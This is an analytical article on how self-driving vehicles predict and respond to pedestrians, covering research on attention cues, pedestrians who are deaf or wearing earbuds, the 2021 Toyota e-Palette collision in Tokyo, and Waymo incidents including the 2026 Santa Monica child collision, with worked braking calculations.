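Early work on crossing prediction treated a pedestrian's attention as an important cue. *Action and intention recognition of pedestrians in urban traffic* (2018) cites experiments in which head orientation and motion were the strongest signs of whether a pedestrian would cross or wait.

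Later models predicted crossing well without a separate input for gaze. In *Is attention to bounding boxes all you need for pedestrian action prediction?*, Achaji, Moreau and colleagues (2021) gave a network only the box around each pedestrian in each video frame. It correctly predicted whether people would cross in 91% of cases on PIE, a dataset of street video from Toronto, and beat earlier methods that used more information. *TrajFusionNet* (2025) uses boxes, the car's speed and images of the scene.

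*Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) measured how much five models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross depended on each input. The researchers shuffled one input at a time among similar scenes, so that a pedestrian's bounding box might be paired with the car's speed from another scene, and recorded how much worse the predictions became. The bounding boxes and the car's speed mattered most. The importance of speed may be misleading, because drivers slow down for people they expect to cross, so the car's speed partly reflects the driver's own prediction. The researchers tested body pose but not gaze on its own.

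Two studies from 2026 tested attention more directly. The first, *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (Li, Feng and Krueger, 2026), had people in virtual reality headsets walk across the path of a driverless shuttle. The headsets recorded exactly where they looked, which no car could do. A model given only motion and distance made predictions for two seconds ahead that were off by 23.9 centimetres on average. Adding head direction cut this error by 3%, and adding eye direction cut it by 4%. Adding a yes-or-no label for whether the person was looking at a shuttle didn't help.

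The gain from eye direction was statistically significant but less than a centimetre. It was largest, at about 5%, when the shuttle and the pedestrian were heading in similar directions and the pedestrian had to turn to see the shuttle.

In the second study, *MamMA*, Long, Jin and colleagues (2026) labelled pedestrians in three datasets as normal or distracted and predicted their paths 4.8 seconds ahead. Distracted people were generally harder to predict. In one dataset, recorded by a robot, the average errors of seven existing models were 24 to 45 centimetres larger for them than for pedestrians overall. But giving the new model the labels hardly helped. In the dataset where the researchers tested the model with and without them, the average error for distracted people fell from 31 to 29 centimetres, and the error in their final position from 54 to 51. A human had supplied the labels, so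 an automatic detector would probably do worse.

One explanation is that a phone user's tracking history already shows her slow or wandering walk, so the label adds little information. These tests also average the error over many uneventful walks, so a cue that matters only when someone fails to notice a car would barely change the score, even if using it prevented a serious crash. The results are good evidence that attention labels barely improve ordinary path prediction, but they don't show whether a car should give distracted people more room.

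### Slow for phone users, or for everyone

Some researchers argue that a car should recognise inattention and respond to it. Rangesh and Trivedi argue that a car should judge the risk each pedestrian poses and be more careful around the riskier ones, and Wang and colleagues suggest special care around people the car detects as distracted. The car can't rely on distracted pedestrians to help avoid a collision by stopping or stepping aside, as attentive ones do. If it treated everyone as distracted, it would drive very slowly along any busy street.

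Phone use would be most useful as a cue when a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, because the tracker has no motion to measure, but it is also ambiguous there. Rangesh and Trivedi cite a simulator study in which distracted people waited longer before crossing and took longer to set off, but also looked left and right less often and were more likely to be hit. Someone reading a phone at the kerb may therefore be less likely to step out in the next second, but at greater risk if she does.

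The opposing position is that any pedestrian may be inattentive, so the car should set its speed by where she is, how she is moving and how much room she has to step into the road. This works for people lost in thought, deep in conversation or wearing earbuds, whom a phone detector would miss. It also works at distances where the camera can't resolve a hand. The drawback is that trips take longer, because the car has to slow for many people who would have waited.

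Tadano and colleagues compared versions of both positions, using a robotic wheelchair in a corridor. Twelve students walked towards the wheelchair in 252 trials, sometimes while texting. One version of the software predicted each person's path and kept a margin of 0.5 metres around it. A second made the same prediction but kept 0.5 metres only for people whose posture suggested they were using a phone, and 0.3 metres for everyone else. A third made no prediction.

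The students rated the version that recognised texting as smoother than the one with a single margin (4.89 versus 4.14 on a seven-point scale), although measured smoothness and travel time were practically the same.

The researchers credit the better ratings to a wider margin around distracted people, which they say made the robot's intentions clearer. This doesn't fit their settings, because both versions gave distracted people 0.5 metres, and the single-margin version gave attentive people more room than the other did. The wheelchair did swerve further on average when it recognised texting, by 36 centimetres compared with 31. The settings don't explain this difference, which may be partly chance, as there were only 12 participants. The equal travel times offer some support for treating everyone alike, though a corridor with one person in it is the easiest place to do so. A wheelchair at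 walking pace can also stop almost at once, unlike a car.

A car could combine the two positions by driving more cautiously when it detects a pedestrian using a phone, but never less cautiously when it doesn't. Its base speed would then be safe for an inattentive person, and a phone user it missed would be no worse off than if the car had no detector. The detector would also add less, since the car would already be driving carefully around everyone.

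### The view from the kerb

In December 2024 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler described how driverless cars treat a pedestrian they predict will wait. At a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco, he took one step off the kerb and stopped to see whether Waymo's driverless taxis would let him cross. Often, he wrote, "the car would zip right past". Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*, which quotes the column, reports that he documented more than a dozen such cars in a week, on a road with a 35 mph limit. Some passed while he stood on a small median halfway across.

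According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion. Someone might be about to cross or just "milling around waiting for someone". Waymo added that a car might not stop if vehicles in adjacent lanes weren't yielding. Fowler objected that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk, whatever the software predicts. He also pointed out that a driverless car in California could not yet get a meaningful traffic ticket, as Ionescu (2024) reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*.

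Fowler was an attentive pedestrian who stood still and watched the car, so the prediction that he would wait was correct. But he waited partly because the car kept coming. If a car drives on whenever it predicts that people will wait, they usually will, and a developer who checks only whether the predictions came true would see nothing wrong. The dispute is about the planner, which sent the car first because Fowler was cautious.

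The same choice is riskier with someone reading a phone. Suppose she pauses one step into the crosswalk, 2 metres from the car's path, to finish a message, then walks on without looking up. At 1.4 metres per second, she reaches it in 1.4 seconds. A car doing 35 mph covers 22 metres in that time and needs about 33 metres to stop, on the same assumptions as before. If it is 25 metres away when she sets off, it can't stop before reaching her. Her forward motion is a reliable signal, but it comes too late, so the car has to slow down while she is still standing there.

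Fowler's trials can't show how often this would happen, because he chose one crosswalk, knew what he was testing and never walked into a car's path. They also tested Waymo's software as of late 2024. But they do show that Waymo's cars sometimes kept going past a person already in the crosswalk, relying on him to stay where he was.

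## Pedestrians who cannot hear or see the car: earbuds, deafness and blindness

Pedestrians can hear cars they aren't looking at, such as one coming up behind them. *The Influence of Different Auditory Stimuli on Attentiveness and Responsiveness* ranks hearing second only to sight for taking part in traffic safely. Pedestrians can also tell from the sound roughly where a car is and how fast it is approaching, so they know which way to look.

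Earbuds muffle the sound of a car, and whatever is playing masks more of it. A deaf person may hear nothing, and someone who is hard of hearing may hear the car but look the wrong way. Blind people depend on hearing to detect traffic, so a quiet car can reach them without warning.

*Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the small body of research on deaf pedestrians. In one study, almost half of deaf and hard-of-hearing teenagers had been in traffic accidents, a much higher share than among hearing teenagers. Another study linked moderate deafness to a higher risk of injury, because people had trouble telling where a sound came from. Hearing aids don't reliably solve this problem and can make it worse.

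Many deaf pedestrians compensate by being careful. In a field study, they sought eye contact with approaching drivers, which is impossible with a driverless car, and used hand gestures to ask drivers to slow down.

### Headphone wearers in crash reports

*Headphone use and pedestrian injury and death in the United States* (Lichenstein, Smith and colleagues) searched news archives and injury databases for pedestrians who were wearing headphones when a vehicle hit them, and found 116 cases between January 2004 and June 2011. The victims' median age was 21, and 81 of them (70%) died. Trains hit 64, cars 32, and other vehicles such as trucks and buses 20. In 34 cases (29%), the report mentioned that a horn or siren had sounded before the impact.

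The evidence that the victims were wearing headphones was fairly good. In 86 cases, it came from police or witnesses. In 13, the only evidence was headphones lying on or near the body.

The study has no comparison group of people who wore headphones near traffic and came to no harm, so it can't show that headphones caused any of these deaths, or even that wearers are at higher risk. The researchers also took 102 of the 116 cases from a news archive. Newspapers are more likely to report deaths and strange accidents, so the 70% death rate is probably far above the true rate. The researchers suggest that some victims may have been drunk or suicidal, especially those who stayed in front of a train despite its horn.

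The series must also be missing most cases. Vehicles killed at least 4,000 pedestrians a year in the United States at the time, or about 30,000 over the study period. If 1% of them had been wearing headphones by coincidence, that would be 300 deaths, well over three times the number in the series. The rise from 16 cases in 2004–2005 to 47 in 2010–2011 could reflect more headphones, more press interest, or both.

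The figures can show only a limited amount about cars because a large share of them involve trains. A train can't swerve and needs a very long distance to stop, so its horn may be the only protection a person on the track has, whereas a car can usually brake.

Studies have found only weak evidence that listening to music makes pedestrians cross less safely. Lichenstein and colleagues describe a simulated street crossing with 36 adults, in which people on hands-free phone calls took longer to cross but people listening to music did not. Researchers who watched 131 pedestrians at real intersections also found riskier crossing among people talking on the phone but not among those with music players. A larger study of 866 pedestrians linked distraction to slightly less cautious crossing, but it counted eating, drinking and smoking as distractions along with headphones. The first two studies were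 small and could have missed a modest effect. They suggest that conversation takes more attention than music, but they don't show what happens when a wearer fails to hear a car she hasn't seen.

Electric cars have since provided an indirect test, because they are harder for everyone to hear. A British study of data from 2013 to 2017, described by BMJ Group, found that electric and hybrid cars posed a higher risk to pedestrians than conventional ones, particularly in cities. *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles* (Wadud, 2025) used newer British data and found that fully electric cars were no more likely to hit pedestrians than combustion cars. According to heise online's *Traffic safety*, the rates for 2019 to 2023 were 57.8 pedestrian accidents per billion miles for electric cars and 58.9 for combustion cars.

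One possible reason for the change is that electric cars became louder. Scimex's *Electric cars no more likely to be involved in pedestrian accidents* reports that casualty rates for electric and hybrid cars dropped in 2019, after artificial warning sounds were introduced. But newer cars also differ in other ways, including better emergency braking, so the sounds may not have caused the drop.

The studies and investigations cited here include no driverless crash in which earbuds were a deciding factor. Such a case could easily go unnoticed because, as Lichenstein and colleagues point out, reporters at the scene may not learn whether a victim was wearing headphones.

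### An earbud is about one pixel wide

A car can seldom detect an earbud at a useful distance. The 1,920-pixel camera from the phone example has 32 pixels per degree. An earbud 2 centimetres across, 30 metres away, covers an angle of

0.02/30 × 57.3 ≈ 0.038 degrees,

which is 0.038 × 32 ≈ 1.2 pixels. At 20 metres, the stopping distance at 25 mph, it covers 1.8 pixels. A 17-megapixel camera with the same view would be roughly 4,800 pixels wide and would give the earbud about 3 pixels at 30 metres. Large headphones with 8-centimetre cups are easier, at about 5 pixels even on the coarser camera. Hair or a hood can hide either kind, and so can the wearer's own head if she has only one earbud in.

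Even a perfect earbud detector would reveal little about what the person can hear. The earbud may be playing nothing or may let outside sound through. What looks like an earbud may also be a hearing aid, which is about the same size and sits in the same place.

Deafness itself has no visible sign. Xu and colleagues report that only about one in five people who would benefit from a hearing aid uses one, so most wear no hearing aid that a camera could detect. They also cite a World Health Organization figure of 430 million deaf and hard-of-hearing people, or about one person in twenty.

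Some blind people carry a white cane, which makes their blindness visible. At 30 metres, a cane 1.2 metres long and 1.3 centimetres thick would be up to 73 pixels long but less than one pixel wide on the coarser camera. It is even harder to pick out when held against the body.

The only remaining cue is how the person moves. Someone who walks towards the road without slowing may not have noticed the car, but an attentive person who means to stop can look the same until the last moment. Suppose people who intend to wait start slowing one metre before the kerb. Someone who keeps walking at 1.4 metres per second covers that metre in 0.7 seconds, so the difference shows only 0.7 seconds before they step into the road. A car doing 25 mph travels 8 metres in that time and needs 20 metres to stop.

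A self-driving car can sometimes tell when a pedestrian is using a phone, but it has almost no way to tell when one can't hear it, so it has to drive as if any pedestrian might not know it is there.

### Horns, artificial sounds and displays

A car can still try to alert pedestrians, and the oldest way is to sound the horn. This does no harm if the car brakes at the same time, but it is dangerous if the car first waits to see whether the person stops. Suppose a woman wearing earbuds walks into the path of a car that is 25 metres away and travelling at 25 mph. If the car starts its response at once, it stops in 20 metres. If it sounds the horn and waits one second first, it has 14 metres left and hits her at about 21 mph, assuming the same reaction time and braking. The one-second delay in Uber's software was similar, except that the car was waiting for the operator to act, not the pedestrian.

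Electric cars also make an artificial sound at low speed. The US Department of Transportation says the federal rule requiring this sound is meant to help blind and other pedestrians detect quiet vehicles. According to SEMA (2018), a trade association for the car-parts industry, the rule applies up to 19 mph because tyre and wind noise should be loud enough above that speed.

Street noise can drown out such sounds. *Effect of Environmental Noise, Distance and Warning Sound on Pedestrians' Auditory Detectability* cites an experiment in which people couldn't always hear even a combustion-engine car against background noise of 67 decibels. Even when people hear a car, they can't tell from the sound whether it will stop.

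Researchers have proposed adding lights, text or spoken messages to the outside of driverless cars to communicate with pedestrians. Xu and colleagues tested several of these in virtual reality with 16 hearing people and 16 who were deaf or hard of hearing. The simulated car had no display, a light strip, a light strip with text, or a light strip with a pedestrian symbol, each tested with and without speech.

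People stepped into the road after 7.1 seconds on average when the car had no display, and after 6.0 seconds when it had lights and text. Speech made them feel safer and trust the car more, but didn't change when they stepped out. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants looked at the car for longer than hearing participants did (5.0 seconds versus 3.3), which fits the caution seen on real streets. On a seven-point scale, they rated the need for visual displays at 6.4 and for sound at 4.3. Thirteen of the 16 wore hearing aids or implants during the test, so the results for speech mostly concern people with some hearing.

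A second experiment, *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026), varied the car's sound and the background noise while keeping a visual display on the car. The car made its normal electric-vehicle sound, either alone, with a bell, or with the spoken messages "I'm stopping" and "I'm stopped". The virtual street was either fairly quiet, at about 58 decibels, or had a market and a building site nearby, at about 70. The car's normal sound averaged 64 decibels, so the noise on the loud street was about four times as intense as the car's sound.

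Hearing participants rated both additions as useful. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average rating rose from 0.04 for the normal sound to 0.88 with the bell and 1.16 with speech. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants rated the bell at −0.09 and speech at 0.00, and the experiment showed no benefit for them from either. Noise also removed much of the benefit of speech. With speech on, participants rated their own safety at an average of 2.00 in the quiet street and 1.24 in the loud one, on a scale from −3 to 3.

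Only 11 participants were deaf or hard of hearing, and their average age was 54, compared with 26 for the hearing group, so age may explain some of the difference between the groups. Neither experiment tested headphones. The closest condition in either was loud street noise.

Blind people can't see a display on the bumper, so the car has to signal to them with sound. Xu and colleagues summarise earlier research in which blind and low-vision people preferred speech to other sounds, and messages with more content reduced their mental effort. Bells are more ambiguous. In another study, some listeners heard a bell as calm and inviting, while others heard the same bell as an urgent warning. Spoken instructions are risky because a car that announces "safe to cross" controls only its own movement, and traffic in the next lane may not stop. Volvo and others advise against having driverless cars give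 such instructions.

These experiments mostly measured how comfortable people felt and how soon they started crossing when a car was already stopping for them. Neither experiment had any collisions, across 944 crossings in total. The results are reasonable evidence that displays help people who are looking at the car, including many deaf people, but they don't show that a display would alert people who haven't looked up, who are most at risk.

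### The Toyota bus in the Paralympic village

On 26 August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette, a small electric bus, collided with a visually impaired athlete at a crosswalk in the Paralympic village in Tokyo. Insurance Journal's *Toyota to Restart Paralympic Village Driverless Vehicles Following Accident* (2021) named him as Aramitsu Kitazono. He was not seriously hurt, but cuts and bruises forced him to withdraw from his judo event.

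The fullest account is the official report, *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023), by Japan's automated vehicle accident investigation committee. It classifies the bus as Level 2, or driver assistance. The bus steered and controlled its speed along a fixed route, but an operator on board had to watch for danger and brake when necessary. He had touchscreen buttons marked GO and SLOW DOWN and a separate emergency stop button, but no ordinary steering wheel or brake pedal.

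The bus carried lidar and could detect objects over a wide area, but it braked only for those inside certain zones. One ran along its route and extended about 30 centimetres beyond each side of the bus. Another covered the area within 50 centimetres of the front and sides. A third covered the bus's lane on the crosswalk and the pavement nearby.

When the operator pressed GO near a crosswalk, the software removed the pavement from the third zone, because guards directing traffic often stood on that stretch and the bus might otherwise have stopped for them repeatedly.

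The committee combined the vehicle's log with video from its cameras:

| Seconds before the bus stopped | Bus and operator | Athlete |
|---|---|---|
| 28.1 | Sensors detect someone else near the crosswalk, and the bus later slows | Not yet involved |
| 9.1 | Operator presses GO just before the bus comes to a halt | Walking along the pavement |
| 5 | Operator looks towards the athlete | Walking, looking down and to the left |
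| 4 | Bus starts to enter the crosswalk | Turning towards the crosswalk |
| 2.2 | Operator presses SLOW DOWN at about 6 km/h | About to start crossing |
| 1.3 | Sensors detect him within 50 cm, and normal braking starts | Approaching the left side of the bus |
| 1.0 | Sensors detect him within 30 cm, and emergency braking starts | At or very near the side of the bus |
| 0 | Bus stops | Has touched the bus and fallen |
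| 0.9 after | Operator presses the emergency stop | |

The automatic braking worked as designed, but far too late. The athlete was walking at about 1.2 metres per second, so he could cover the last 50 centimetres in 0.4 seconds, but the bus took 1.3 seconds to stop after detecting him at that distance. On these figures, the side zone would have had to reach about 1.5 metres from the bus for it to stop in time, and the bus would then have braked for many people just standing at the kerb.

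It is unclear whether the sensors had detected him earlier, because the emergency stop button cut all power to the bus and erased the detailed sensor data before the bus had saved it. But the surviving record contains no evidence that perception failed. The bus did not brake for him while he was on the pavement because pressing GO had made the software ignore people there.

#### Who expected him to stop

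With the pavement excluded, safety depended on the operator's judgement of what the athlete would do. The operator looked towards the athlete about five seconds before the bus stopped. He may have assumed the athlete would wait, or that the guard would hold him back, because the guard was facing the bus and holding out a baton in the direction it was travelling.

The guard made a similar assumption. He had seen the athlete coming but couldn't tell from his appearance how severe his disability was. The athlete had a white cane but wasn't holding it in front of him. The guard gestured for him to stop but didn't call out, although the security company had told its guards to warn people aloud. A trained guard at a crosswalk in a Paralympic village didn't recognise that a man might be unable to see his signal, so it is hard to expect a camera to recognise this reliably.

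The guards' manual also wrongly gave the bus priority, although Toyota and the organisers both understood that pedestrians had priority.

The committee found that the operator could have predicted the crossing about four seconds before the bus stopped, when the athlete turned towards the crosswalk. Allowing for normal reaction time, it estimated that the operator pressed SLOW DOWN 0.8 to 1.2 seconds late. It couldn't determine whether pressing the emergency stop button instead would have prevented the collision, because Toyota did not supply figures on how quickly the emergency brakes took effect.

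The committee accepted the decision to leave this prediction to a person. It knew of no standard technology, as of October 2019, that could fully predict whether a pedestrian would enter a crosswalk. Full prediction is a rather demanding standard. Any tracker that measures speed can distinguish a guard standing still from an athlete walking towards the crosswalk. A rule that ignored stationary people but stopped for anyone moving towards the crosswalk would have handled both correctly, though it would also have caused some needless stops.

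#### Conflicting accounts and Toyota's changes

Toyota's early statements don't entirely match the log. The Drive's *Toyota Suspends All e-Palette Autonomous Service Following Pedestrian Crash* reported that the company's chief executive, Akio Toyoda, put the speed at "around one or two kilometers an hour", but the log shows about 6 km/h before braking. Toyoda may have meant the speed at contact, when the bus was already slowing. In an analysis four days after the collision, Toyota (2021) placed the operator's emergency braking before the impact. In the log, the operator pressed the button almost a second after the bus had stopped. The log's timing isn't exact, but an error that large seems unlikely.

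Police referred the operator to prosecutors on suspicion of negligent driving causing injury and found no problem with the vehicle's functions or structure, according to Jiji Press's *Papers Sent on Toyota Worker over Paralympic Village Accident* (2022). The committee, whose job was to prevent further accidents rather than assign blame, cited the late braking, the guard's silence and poor planning of the junction as causes. Toyota had asked for traffic signals at every crosswalk. The organisers declined, citing cost and power supply, and put two guards at the junction, where Toyota thought six were necessary.

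The bus went back into service on 31 August. Toyota switched acceleration, braking and stopping to manual control and added crew members. The number of guides at the village's intersections rose from six to more than 20, with separate guides for vehicles and pedestrians. Toyota's published list of measures doesn't include any change to the zones where the bus braked automatically.

Toyota also made the approach sound louder. The bus was already making a sound that met the legal standard, but the athlete may not have noticed it. He declined to take part in the investigation, and the committee had no record of how noisy the street was, so nobody knows whether a louder sound would have stopped him.

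## A child running out from between stopped cars: Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance. An SUV had apparently hidden her until about a second before the impact, so the main question is how fast a car should drive past a place where a child might be out of sight.

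The fullest account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from a school security camera and the Waymo. The car, a Jaguar with nobody inside, had just dropped off a passenger on Pearl Street in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and headed north. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane.

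The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue through the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She went round the front of her vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its right headlight. It stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

The crash happened on a clear day and a dry road, in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, a site visit written before the NTSB published its report, says the car was speeding at 17 mph in the 15 mph zone. The NTSB's location for the crash contradicts that. But the car had left the slower zone only about two seconds before the impact, and the NTSB doesn't say how fast it was going in that zone.

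### Double-parked or waiting in line

The early accounts differ over the setting. Waymo's blog post *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes a "young pedestrian" who suddenly entered the road from behind a tall SUV, but it doesn't mention a school.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into the crash on 28 January. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

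Waymo's formal crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes vehicles stopped in the opposing lane instead of a double-parked SUV, which is consistent with the queue in the NTSB's reconstruction. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), published the day after the NTSB's report, still mentioned the double-parked SUV.

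People double-park outside a school to let children out, so a driver passing double-parked cars should be ready for a child. Vehicles waiting at a stop sign are usually just traffic, so the NTSB's version makes this girl's crossing somewhat harder to foresee. But a queue outside a school at 8:30 is still a likely place for a child to get out, and other vehicles nearby may well have been double-parked.

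### Six miles per hour or fourteen

Waymo says its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked hard from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also says that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo used the same kind of benchmark in its collision avoidance tests.

The NTSB has confirmed the 17 mph speed and the braking, but it hasn't published the speed at contact or when the car detected the child. The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure is hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

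If Waymo's figures are right, the difference matters a great deal to the child. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a 14 mph impact has

14²/6² ≈ 5.4

times the energy of one at 6 mph. A car is so much heavier than a child that it barely slows when it hits her. For comparison, a falling object reaches 6 mph after dropping 37 centimetres and 14 mph after dropping 2 metres. (How badly a child is hurt also depends on which part of her body the car hits and how she lands.)

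Waymo's two speeds also reveal roughly how much slower its simulated driver was to react. Assume that the car and the simulated driver both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the figure used in the earlier examples, and that the brakes reach full force at once. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes

(7.6² − 2.7²)/(2 × 7) ≈ 3.6 metres,

while slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes only 1.3 metres. The simulated driver must therefore have started braking 2.3 metres later, which at 17 mph is 0.3 seconds.

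The impact speed depends heavily on that delay. A driver 0.15 seconds slower than the car would have hit her at about 11 mph, and a driver half a second slower would have hit her at the full 17 mph. Many drivers would probably be at least half a second slower than a computer, because they have to recognise the danger and move a foot to the brake. So 14 mph seems a fair estimate of the impact speed for a human approaching at the same speed, though it may be too low.

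The point of impact allows a rough check of Waymo's claim that the car detected the girl immediately. The Jaguar is about 1.9 metres wide. If she came into view a metre to its left and ran at 3 metres per second, she needed about 0.9 seconds to reach its right headlight. Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes 0.7 seconds, which leaves 0.2 seconds for the car to detect her and start braking. Her starting distance and running speed are guesses, so this shows only that the claim is plausible. Children are harder for detectors to find than adults are, but nothing published so far suggests that this delayed the car's braking.

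### One mile per hour slower

The car came close to stopping in time. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over each metre. The distance that took the car from 17 mph to 6 would therefore have been enough to stop it completely from

√(17² − 6²) = √253 ≈ 16 mph.

This assumes that the girl emerged at the same distance from the car and that it braked equally hard. The actual braking rate doesn't affect the result. A slower car also travels less far before its brakes act, which raises the figure slightly, to between 16.1 and 16.3 mph for reaction times of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. Either way, a car traveling at 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet earlier, would have stopped without touching her.

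A braking car spends more time in each metre as it slows down, so it loses most of its speed in the last few metres. This is why one mile per hour could make the difference between no contact and contact at 6 mph.

The calculation doesn't show that Waymo was at fault, since nobody could have known beforehand that the car had to be going no faster than 16 mph to stop in time. If the girl had emerged one metre closer, the car would have hit her at about 10 mph, and the highest safe speed would have been roughly 14 mph.

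The assumption about distance also leaves out timing. A slower car would have reached the gap later, when she was further across. The actual car hit her near its far headlight, so a delay of a few tenths of a second might have let her get clear even without braking. But a slower car could equally have reached the gap just as a different child stepped into its path, so it makes more sense to judge a speed by the distance it leaves for stopping.

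McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), a teaching note on business law, suggests that the braking figures would be central to Waymo's defence against claims of negligence or a defective product. The figures are good evidence of how the car reacted, but they provide little evidence of whether 17 mph was a careful speed, which a negligence claim would also have to consider.

### Planning for people the car can't see

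A planner can't predict the path of a child the sensors haven't detected, but it can work out where a child could be hidden. The software marks the space a laser pulse passes through as empty and the space behind a vehicle that blocks the pulse as unknown. This produces a map of blind spots like the one Autoware gives its planner.

The next step is to place an imaginary person, sometimes called a phantom pedestrian, at the edge of each blind spot that is large enough to hold one. The planner then checks whether the car could stop if that person came out. Suppose the edge is y metres to the side of the car's path and the person moves at speed u. She reaches the path after y/u seconds. The car, with reaction time t and deceleration a, needs t + v/a seconds to stop from speed v. To be certain of standing still before she gets there, it has to keep to

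v ≤ a(y/u − t).

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the highest safe speeds are:

| Space between blind spot and car's path | Person walking (1.4 m/s) | Child running (3 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 6.5 mph | 0.5 mph |
| 2 metres | 18 mph | 6 mph |

Steering a metre further away from the stopped cars helps as much as a large cut in speed. But even with 2 metres of space, a car would have to creep past every line of parked cars to be sure of avoiding every child who runs out. No passenger would accept that, and few human drivers go that slowly.

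The alternative is to weigh a possible collision by its probability. Passing a five-car queue, about 30 metres long, at 10 mph instead of 17 takes 2.8 seconds longer. Suppose that slowing down prevents a collision with a child once in every million queues on an ordinary street, but once in every 10,000 outside a school at drop-off time. Preventing one collision would then add a total of 32 days of travel time on the ordinary street and about 8 hours outside the school. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a planner that always weighs delay against safety in the same way could reasonably keep its speed on the ordinary street and slow down outside the school.

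The difficult part is estimating the probabilities. The planner can use a map to locate schools, a clock to identify when children arrive, and sensors to detect cues such as children on the pavement, a crossing guard, or a car door opening. But collisions with children are too rare to supply enough data for each combination of these cues, so developers would have to rely on near misses, simulation and judgement.

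A planner trained on human driving might learn to slow down near schools even if it doesn't model phantom pedestrians. It would also learn from the drivers who don't slow down, unless its developers removed or outweighed those examples.

Waymo hasn't made public how its planner handled the queue on 24th Street. The car was doing 17 mph where the limit was 25. It may have slowed down for the school, or it may still have been speeding up after its left turn. The girl crossed behind the fourth vehicle in the queue, probably about 25 metres from the stop sign, and a car that leaves a turn at 10 mph can reach 17 mph over that distance with gentle acceleration. A log of the car's target speed would show which explanation is right.

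### Reacting or anticipating

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman argues that Waymo's comparison starts too late, when the child is already visible. In Waymo's figures, the simulated driver appears to start at the same 17 mph as the car, so the comparison doesn't account for a driver who would have approached more slowly.

Koopman thinks the right comparison is a careful and competent human driver who adjusts to the risks of the place. He considers a child appearing from between vehicles normal at school dropoff. Six days before the Santa Monica crash, a robotaxi run by another company, Zoox, hit an opening car door. Zoox called contact unavoidable, but Koopman argues that a careful driver who had seen someone park might have slowed down or moved over before the door opened.

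On this view, fast reflexes could hide a fault. A car that always brakes superbly at the last moment will look better than a human in Waymo's model, however often it gets into situations where it needs to. The College Towns article, whose author supports self-driving cars, similarly concludes that an ordinary driver going slowly past the Santa Monica school might have done better than a robot with superhuman reactions.

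Waymo's defenders can reply that Koopman's careful driver is rarer than he suggests. Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many humans, and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder. Leonora Camner, a local parent and member of Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets, also called speeding and distracted drivers the main threat to children, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*. Replacing such drivers with Waymo's cars would make children safer, even if an ideal driver would have gone slower than the Waymo did.

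Hindsight may also distort judgments of the collision, because a driver passing the queue beforehand sees only vehicles waiting at a stop sign and doesn't know that one gap hides a child. A rule requiring drivers to crawl past every such queue would have to apply on thousands of streets where nobody ever runs out.

The next table shows how much speed and reaction time each matter by applying the same braking as before to several drivers. The assumed delay between the girl emerging and the start of braking is 0.2 seconds for the computer, 0.5 seconds for the attentive human and 1 second for the ordinary driver.

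| Driver | Approach speed | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 17 mph | 6 mph |
| Computer | 16 mph | No contact |
| Attentive human | 25 mph | 25 mph |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Attentive human | 12 mph | No contact |
| Ordinary driver | 12 mph | 12 mph |

An attentive human driving at 12 mph would have avoided the girl despite reacting more slowly than the car, which supports Koopman. But an ordinary driver at the same cautious speed would have hit her at twice the car's impact speed. That driver would have had to be going under 9 mph to stop in time. Anyone driving at the legal limit would have hit her before the brakes took effect, with about 17 times the energy of the actual impact.

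Waymo is therefore probably right that its car did better than most people would have. Koopman's objection still holds, because it doesn't depend on what most people do. A computer can react quickly and also slow down outside a school. From 12 mph, the car would have had room to stop even if the girl had emerged nearly two metres closer. The modelled 14 mph isn't evidence about whether the car should have been going 12 mph.

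A better benchmark would also model how fast a careful driver approaches. Waymo could measure how fast careful people drive past queues outside schools at drop-off time, start the simulated driver at that speed, and then have the child run out. People could dispute which drivers count as careful, but the comparison would at least include the part of driving that Koopman says is missing.

### The federal investigations

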